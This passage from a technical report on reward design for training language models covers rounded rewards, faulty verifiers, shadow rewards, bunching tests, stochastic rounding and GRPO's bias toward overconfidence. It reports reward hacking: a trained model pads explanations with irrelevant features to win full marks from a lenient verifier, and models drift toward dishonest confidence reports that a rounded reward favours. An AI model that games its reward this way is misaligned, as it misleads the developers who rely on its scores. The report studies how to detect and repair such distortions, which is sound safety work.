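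The gap between the rounded and exact rewards on the same answer is a much more sensitive signal of distortion than the level of either reward. Suppose again that the scorer rounds the Brier reward to tenths, and a model with a belief of 0.7 drifts from reporting 0.7 to reporting 0.8. Its average rounded reward rises from 0.78 to 0.82, while its average exact reward falls from 0.79 to 0.78. Random variation in the outcomes would hide this fall of 0.01 unless the designer averaged over more than 4,000 answers at each stage. The gap doesn't have this noise, because the rounded reward is 0.01 below the exact one at a report of 0.7 and 0.04 above it at 0.8, whether the answer is right or wrong.

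Arunkumar and colleagues tested the idea by training a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several faulty verifiers. They sampled eight explanations at a time and used the exact score of each as the shadow reward. The table gives the average true score on 96 new cases, with two numbers where they ran the training twice. The model started at 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training | Steps with no learning signal |
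|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Does not penalise irrelevant features | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
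| Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

In the second row, the shadow reward showed a failure that the trained reward did not. In the first of these two runs, the verifier's score on the new cases ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late example cited eight features, five irrelevant, and the verifier gave it full marks. The explanations did not get longer, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the change.

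Two of the verifiers are coarse in this report's sense. One did not distinguish similar features, so it gave credit for naming the wrong member of a group. It still ranked explanations almost correctly, and training on it gave scores only 0.027 and 0.065 below the average for the exact verifier. The other checked only the decision and gave nearly every explanation the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

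The size of the gap between a verifier's score and the true score is a poor warning sign by itself. The verifier that lacked a rule ended training with a score more than 0.3 below the true one, yet it did little or no harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. Designers should watch for a gap that changes during training.

Arunkumar and colleagues also conclude that, for the same amount of misranking that reaches the model, verifiers that score too generously do 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. This difference appears only after allowing for the many steps in which the generous verifier gave every explanation the same reward. Without that adjustment, the generous verifier in the second row and the 15% misreading rate, which makes scores too low, had similar selection errors and lowered the true score by similar amounts, about 0.22 and 0.21.

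They repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The padding appeared again, and the verifier in the second row lowered the true score in all ten runs, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.22 in the first experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. An audit like this can therefore suggest which verifiers are dangerous, but not how much harm they will do.

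### What a shadow reward can miss

A shadow reward helps only if it contains information that the trained reward lacks. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier's verdicts are the only information about correctness, a complete record of training, including every answer, reward and update, looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. Any alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both cases. An unrounded Brier reward can reveal harm from rounding, but not that the verifier marked a wrong answer as right, because both rewards contain that mistake.

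One remedy is to independently audit a random sample of the accepted answers. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the sample must be about 3,000 to have the same chance.

Most tasks have no exact verifier, so the shadow reward is itself imperfect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training verifier's marks with those of a panel of stronger models. With a strong training verifier, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the two average rewards stayed close throughout training, but the panel still rejected 15 to 28% of the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. Averages can hide such disagreements, so they are worth logging for each answer. Not all of them are evidence of exploitation, because ordinary marking errors will make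 up a large share of the new credits if a model newly meets only a few criteria. The rejected share did not grow during training, which also fits ordinary errors.

An exact score can still hide a problem if it combines several measures. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding model on five real security policies. It still cited nearly every feature, but it had the highest average score of the six models they compared, 0.779 against 0.728 for the untrained model. Each real decision depended on only one or two features, and the policies had few features in total, so citing everything lowered the score only slightly. Logging separate counts of the relevant features the model found and the irrelevant ones it added would have shown the padding.

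### Bunching at a threshold

After training, a threshold may leave a trace in the distribution of exact scores. If answers earn a reward only above a certain score, and the model can adjust its answers slightly, unusually many will score just above the threshold and unusually few just below it. Economists call this bunching. They distinguish a notch, where the payoff itself jumps, from a kink, where only its slope changes. Rounded rewards and pass marks create notches. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the use of this pattern as a research method, which began with taxes and has spread to other fields.

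Suppose an essay grader computes exact scores out of 100 and pays a reward for 70 or more. These are invented counts for a trained model. The expected counts come from a straight line through the bins further from the threshold, which rise by four per bin:

| Score | Expected essays | Actual essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 66 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 66 to 68 | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| 68 to 70 | 56 | 26 | −30 |
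| 70 to 72 | 60 | 98 | +38 |
| 72 to 74 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 74 to 76 | 68 | 68 | 0 |

The bin just above the threshold has 38 extra essays, and the two bins below it are short by the same number. If the line is right, about 35% of the essays that would have scored from 66 to 70 moved over the threshold. A simple count test uses only the 124 essays in the two bins next to the threshold. We would expect about 64 of them to score above 70, with a standard deviation of less than 6, but 98 did, which is far too many to be chance.

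*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) proposed a more general test, which estimates the height of the distribution separately on each side of the threshold. The test builds a histogram in which no bin crosses the threshold, then fits a straight line to the bins on each side, giving the most weight to the nearest. If the fit uses only two bins on each side, the line on the left goes through 44 and 26 and reaches 17 at the threshold score of 70. The line on the right goes through 64 and 98 and reaches 115. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of these two heights, log(115/17) = 1.91. Without bunching, both lines would reach 58 and the statistic would be zero. In practice the bins are much narrower, and the result depends on how many of them the fit uses.

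Rounding alone can cause bunching. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) studied American fuel-economy labels, which round miles per gallon to a whole number, so 29.49 becomes 29 and 29.50 becomes 30. Among ratings next to a rounding boundary, about 56% of highway ratings and 54% of city ratings were on the favourable side, more than chance would explain. A tax on inefficient cars, with thresholds one mile per gallon apart at ratings ending in .5, had a stronger effect. From 1991 to 2009, 150 taxed models were rated exactly at a threshold, which put them in the lower tax band, while only 99 had ratings ending in .4. Cars and light trucks exempt from the tax showed no such pattern.

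### False alarms and blind spots in the density tests

*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) points out that bunching is evidence of a response only if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. Estimating the size of the response takes stronger assumptions, because nobody observes what the nearby scores would have been without the threshold. AI developers have an advantage over economists because they can run the starting model on the same prompts. But training also changes scores for other reasons, so a better comparison is a model trained the same way without the threshold.

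Scores that take only a few values commonly cause false alarms. If a program either works or doesn't, many programs will pass all ten tests and few will pass nine, even if the model has never seen a pass mark. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) notes that assuming a continuous score is often inadequate, and describes a version of McCrary's test that counts cases on each side of the cutoff. Counting does not solve the problem in the ten-test example, because the counts there are uneven even without manipulation.

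Real bunching can also be harmless. If a model revises weak essays until they are good enough to pass, the histogram looks the same as if it had learned a trick that adds two points. Someone has to read the essays just above the threshold to find out which the model did.

The tests can also miss real manipulation. McCrary gives an example in which teachers raise the marks of some pupils who narrowly failed and lower the marks of an equal number who narrowly passed. The two effects cancel, and the histogram stays smooth. A reward that always favours higher scores shouldn't cause this, but a judge that adjusts marks in both directions could. A model that learns to score far above the threshold, for instance by adding a keyword that earns full marks, also leaves no bunch of scores near it.

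A strong incentive can produce only weak bunching. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied income tax in Pakistan, where the tax on a person's whole income jumped at certain thresholds. People just above a threshold could have taken home more by working and earning slightly less. About 90% of wage earners in these ranges, and 50 to 80% of the self-employed, stayed there anyway. Many seem to have been unaware of the incentive or unable to adjust. A language model may similarly fail to respond because it rarely samples the answers that would earn a higher reward, and it may start to respond with longer training.

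### Round numbers and habit

People and language models favour round numbers even when the reward isn't rounded, so a cluster of reports at 0.8 may not be the result of a rounded reward. In an experiment reported in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), about 55% of people's probability estimates on a 100-point scale were multiples of five, compared with the 21% or so expected if they had used all the numbers equally.

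Such clusters can also appear in markets without a payoff that explains them. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2018), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found that hourly wages cluster at round amounts in official records. The clustering probably comes from employers' habits or mistakes, because workers don't seem to find $10.00 much more attractive than $9.99. When the researchers offered randomly chosen pay for the same online task, the number of people willing to work did not jump at round amounts.

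### Moving the threshold

The best way to tell whether values cluster at a threshold because of incentives or because people habitually favor certain numbers is to move the threshold and see whether the cluster follows. Sallee and Slemrod used changes in government rules to do this, and found that the clusters did follow. The highest fuel-economy rating subject to the American tax rose every year from 1980 to 1983, and each year most of the cars that would have been just below the new threshold disappeared. Canada introduced a similar scheme without warning in March 2007. Among models that had been close to a better tax or rebate band and whose fuel economy changed by the next model year, 26 ended up just inside the better band and 3 just outside it.

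A developer can run the same experiment on purpose. Suppose a model trained under the Brier reward, rounded to the nearest tenth, often reports 0.8. According to the enumeration, 0.8 is the best report for any belief above 2/3, but the model might also report it out of a habit of using round numbers. The developer can train a second copy from the same starting point with a reward that always rounds down, which moves the rounding boundaries by half a step. The best report is then about 0.7 for beliefs from 1/2 to 5/6, and 1 for higher beliefs. The cluster at 0.8 should split between those two values if it came from the reward, and stay at 0.8 if it came from habit.

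Changing the scale on which the model reports is an easier test because it needs no training. When Dai and Wang changed the top of the scale from 100 to 73, most of the models' reports were still multiples of five, which suggests habit. Changing the number of bins similarly tests a calibration measure. If this reverses the ranking of two models, as it did in one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, the ranking depends partly on the bins.

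A cluster that stays in place is weaker evidence than one that moves. The second copy may report 0.7 so rarely that training has little chance to reinforce it, and the cluster would then remain at 0.8 even though the reward no longer favours it. Checking how often the starting model uses each value and training for longer both help to rule this out. A cluster can also move for the wrong reason, since a new threshold changes how many answers earn a reward and how often a group's rewards tie. Writing down the predicted position before training and trying several thresholds makes this explanation less likely, because a general change in the model's behaviour is unlikely to put the cluster in the predicted place each time.

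## Repairing a coarse signal

The simplest way to repair a rounded reward is to stop rounding it. But some training programs accept only rewards of 0 and 1, and an experimenter may have only one prize to give. In these cases, a coarse reward can still fully preserve the incentive to report truthfully if the scorer rounds at random.

### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding moves a score that lies between two allowed values up or down at random, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. On a grid of tenths, a reward of 0.83 is three tenths of the way from 0.8 to 0.9, so the scorer gives 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.8 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.83. Every report keeps its original expected reward, so the best report is the same as without rounding. For example, a model with a belief of 0.7 gains by reporting 0.8 when the scorer always rounds the Brier reward to the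 nearest tenth, but does best by reporting 0.7 under stochastic rounding.

Random rounding adds noise to the reward. If the grid has step h and the score lies a fraction f of the way from one grid point to the next, the added variance is f(1 − f)h². For the score of 0.83, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.0021, and it can never exceed h²/4, or 0.0025 here. Even without rounding, the reward for an honest report of 0.7 has a variance of 0.034, because it is either 0.91 or 0.51 depending on the outcome.

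Stochastic rounding also works in bandit problems, where a learner has to find the best of several options from their rewards alone. Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and another always pays 0.8. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns both rewards into 1, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Stochastic rounding gives a 1 on 60% of tries for the first option and 80% for the second, and a 0 on the rest. The learner needs about 40 tries of each option before the expected difference between their average rewards is twice its standard error, whereas exact rewards would reveal the better option after one try of each.

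By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). The bound holds for any rewards in that range, so a learning method whose guarantee depends on it keeps the guarantee when each reward is randomly rounded to 0 or 1 in a way that preserves its expected value. The rounding adds noise, but a few more bits remove most of it. Two bits allow four levels, which cuts the largest added variance from 0.25 to 0.028, and three bits cut it to 0.005. The designer has to know the range of rewards in advance, because clipping rewards outside it would change their averages.

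### A random threshold

A one-bit reward can also elicit a probability through a random threshold. The model outputs an answer and a confidence c, and the scorer then draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1. If c is at least t, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If c is below t, the scorer ignores the answer and gives a reward of 1 with probability t, and 0 otherwise.

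A model with belief p has a chance p of being paid in the first case and t in the second. It does better in the first case whenever p is above t, and stating c = p puts it in the better case for every threshold. Averaging over all thresholds gives an expected reward of

∫₀ᶜ p dt + ∫꜀¹ t dt = pc + (1 − c²)/2.

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the report c is p − c, so the expected reward is highest when c equals the belief p. At a belief of 0.7, the expected reward is 0.745 for an honest report, 0.725 for a report of 0.9 and 0.70 for a report of 1.

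Doubling this expected reward and subtracting 1 gives 2pc − c², the expected reward in Damani and colleagues' scheme. The one-bit version therefore also encourages the model to give its best answer.

But the bit is much noisier than the exact reward. Suppose a model gives the same answer with confidences of 0.7 and 0.9, and the answer is right 70% of the time. With exact rewards on the same scale, the expected difference in reward between the two reports is twice its standard error after about 84 such pairs. With one-bit rewards and a separate threshold for each report, it takes about 1,250 pairs.

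### Averaging over thresholds

Each threshold t defines one of the simple decisions in Schervish's theorem, a choice between relying on the answer and taking a fixed chance t instead. Drawing t uniformly gives all the decisions equal weight, as the Brier reward does. Changing the distribution of t produces a different proper rule. If the scorer uses only a few fixed thresholds, the reward reveals only which interval contains the belief, as with Mitchell and Ferro's scores for ranges.

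Tan and colleagues prove a similar result for the abstention scheme of Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Suppose a designer averages this scheme over all thresholds with weights w(t), and counts a stated confidence of c as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. The rewards are then

- ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer, and
- −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

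If the weights are continuous and never negative, and the first integral is finite, honesty and effort are both best responses, and strictly so if every threshold has a positive weight. The weights w(t) = 2(1 − t) give 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is again the reward of Damani and colleagues. Equal weights give c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the hybrid of the Brier and log scores that weakened the incentive to try.

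Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every smooth reward meeting the weak version of their conditions is an average of this kind, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones. A designer can therefore choose a reward by deciding how much each threshold matters to the people who will use the model.

### The binarised scoring rule

Experimenters use one-bit rewards to pay people for honest probabilities. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) introduced one such method, the binarised scoring rule. The experimenter calculates a loss, such as the squared gap between report and outcome, then draws a random number between 0 and a fixed maximum and awards a prize if the loss is below that number. With squared loss and a maximum of 1, a person who reports 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if the event happens, and so wins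 91% of the time. The chance of winning equals the Brier reward, so the rule stochastically rounds that reward to one bit.

Hossain and Okui's rule is meant to remove the effect of attitudes to risk, which don't matter when there is a single prize, as in the ELF lottery. The proof requires that the loss never exceed the maximum threshold, since all losses above it would lead to the same result. The log score meets this condition only if the experimenter limits it first. Hossain and Okui attribute the random-threshold method to Grether, Holt and Karni, who proposed it for eliciting probabilities. Hossain and Okui's rule also works for means, medians and other quantities that minimise an expected loss.

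The random threshold is better for training a model that also chooses its answer, because under the binarised Brier rule the model can always win the prize by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

### People who know the incentives

In their own experiments, Hossain and Okui found that people reported probabilities more accurately under the binarised rule than under ordinary Brier payments. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, set a harder test: whether telling people about the incentives makes them more truthful. Students learned the probability that an experimenter had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example eight in ten, and only had to report it back for a chance to win $8. All of them were told that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else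 they learned about the payments:

| Information about the payments | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

People who saw the chances of winning gave about twice as many false reports, and those reports tended towards 50%. In a fourth group, who saw only their own chances of winning after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In a separate test with no mention of beliefs, most people did not choose the pair of lotteries with the highest overall chance of winning.

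The payments make such choices tempting. If the red urn has a probability of 0.8, reporting 0.7 instead lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. The calculator helped, so some people may have misjudged how the two lotteries combine. Some may also have wanted a reasonable chance of winning in either case. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

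These false reports can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition. When participants had no numerical information about the payments, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study. The gap in reported confidence disappeared when participants were given this information.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards the centre, but they reanalysed the original data rather than testing new people. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that the binarised rule and a random-threshold method did not always produce better data than asking people without a reward.

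A language model in training usually isn't shown a table of payments, so it won't necessarily make the same mistakes, but its incentive to report honestly is just as weak. If an honest report receives a one-bit reward 84% of the time and a slightly cautious one receives it 83% of the time, it takes about 11,000 independent samples of each for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

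### When the scores are already noisy

Sometimes the scores vary enough before rounding that no extra randomness is needed. Suppose a judge's scores for an answer follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the judge then rounds each score to the nearest multiple of h. As the exact score increases, the rounding error repeats in a sawtooth pattern with period h. We can write the sawtooth as a sum of sine waves, the largest of which has period h and height h/π. Averaging that wave over the normal distribution multiplies its height by

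exp(−2π²s²/h²).

The other waves have shorter periods and shrink even faster. The bias that remains depends on where the average score lies between two allowed values:

| Standard deviation as a share of the step (s/h) | exp(−2π²s²/h²) | Largest bias as a share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Noise with a standard deviation of half a step therefore almost eliminates the bias, but a standard deviation of a tenth of a step does little. A scorer can also add noise on purpose. If a Brier reward gets normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 before it is rounded to tenths, rounding changes the expected reward by at most 0.00023. The argument used for ordinary rounding then guarantees that the best report is within about 0.02 of the belief, compared with 0.32 without the noise. Uniform noise exactly one step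 wide removes the bias completely, because it is equivalent to stochastic rounding.

When s is at least about half a step, rounding also adds roughly h²/12 to the variance of the scores. Sheppard's correction, from the 1890s, subtracts this amount. Suppose a judge rates the same answer many times in whole marks, and the ratings have a variance of 0.50. The variance before rounding was then about 0.50 − 0.083 = 0.417, a standard deviation of 0.65 marks. A designer can use this estimate of the judge's noise to choose a rating scale.

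The correction fails when the noise is small. If s is a tenth of a mark and the scores centre on a whole mark, nearly every rating is the same, and the corrected variance is negative. If they centre on a rounding boundary, half the ratings fall on each side and the corrected variance is 0.167, although the true value is 0.01.

### Dividing by the group's spread

Stochastic rounding preserves the average reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still make training favour dishonest reports, as it did in groups of two. The problem also affects large groups if all the samples forecast the same event.

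Suppose the reports in a group are all close to c, with a standard deviation of d, and the reward is the Brier reward. If the event happens, raising a report by a small amount x raises its reward by 2(1 − c)x, and the group's rewards have a standard deviation of 2(1 − c)d. If the event doesn't happen, the reward falls by 2cx and the standard deviation is 2cd. After the division, the change in advantage is x/d in the first case and −x/d in the second. The factors 1 − c and c, which make the best report equal the belief, have cancelled. The average change is

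(2p − 1)x/d,

which is positive whenever p is above 0.5, whatever the current report. Training therefore pushes the reports towards certainty. The same cancellation happens under the log score.

This is what Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed. They first trained a very simple model to predict random yes-or-no events under a log reward. With GRPO, it learned to report the highest allowed probability for events with a true probability above 0.5, and the lowest for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching down a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. These were the calibration errors:

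| Training method | Simulated events | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |

All three methods were almost equally accurate at predicting yes or no, so a designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

One-bit rewards change the effect of the division, but they remove the bias only in groups of two. In such a group, a sample's advantage is 1, 0 or −1, which is its reward minus the other sample's. If the belief is 0.7 and the reports are 0.7 and 0.9, the random-threshold reward gives the 0.9 report an average advantage of 0.725 − 0.745 = −0.02, so training favours the honest report of 0.7. By contrast, the exact Brier reward gave the 0.9 report an average advantage of +0.4.

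In a large group, the bias returns. If the reports are near 0.7 and each has its own threshold, the bits have a standard deviation of 0.21 when the event happens and 0.44 when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives about twice as much weight to the cases that favour a higher report, and the reports would drift up to about 0.91. Leaving out the division reliably fixes this.

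### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier makes random mistakes at known rates, a designer can correct the average reward afterwards. Let a be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. The corrected reward is

(reward − a)/(1 − a − b).

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, the same averages as with a perfect verifier.

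El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out that this correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it only shifts and stretches the rewards and GRPO removes both changes. They therefore applied it to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and to a version of GRPO that divides by an estimate of the standard deviation without verifier errors. They trained small models on the verdicts of imperfect reward models, whose error rates they estimated on a fifth of the training data. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points on school mathematics, and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming.

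These gains may not come from removing errors. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's average cancels the shift, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − a − b). This factor is 1.7 for the reward model behind the largest gain. A designer could make the same change by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This may explain why, in a test with artificial errors, one model reached 71.0% with the correction, 59.8% without it and only 65.7% with error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

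The results also vary a good deal for other reasons. One comparison applied the basic correction to ordinary GRPO, where in theory it should change nothing. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, a larger change than six of the eight gains reported with real reward models.

Gupta and Joshi describe another correction that needs only the rate at which a verifier rejects correct answers. A designer can estimate that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. In an experiment where the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, training with the correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. But the correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rate. Neither correction has been tested on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

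A tolerance causes errors of that kind. In the multiplication example, correcting for the verifier's error rates at the start of training lowers the average reward from 0.8 to 0.76 for rounding and from 0.6 to 0.52 for long multiplication, so rounding still earns more. An average error rate can't show which method produced an answer. Similarly, if a scorer always rounds 0.78 and 0.83 to 0.8, no later calculation on the rounded reward can tell them apart.

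### Noise after rounding

Adding noise after rounding can't restore the lost differences, but it may speed up training. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added small random amounts to rewards that were already discrete, typically with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 52.6% on competition mathematics and from 89.1% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Several models learned as much in 1,000 steps as they did in 9,000 without the noise.

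Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the average update unchanged for the plain expected reward, but the proof doesn't cover GRPO's division. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, noise of 0.03 is tiny compared with the difference of 1 between their rewards. But when all the rewards are equal, the division magnifies the noise, and the model gets random pushes where it would otherwise get none. Consistent with this, the noise had no visible effect when a reward model supplied continuous scores, which rarely tie.

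Improvement after training with random perturbations is weak evidence that the rewards became more informative, since the perturbations might instead help the model explore, as Wei and colleagues suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which completely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause.
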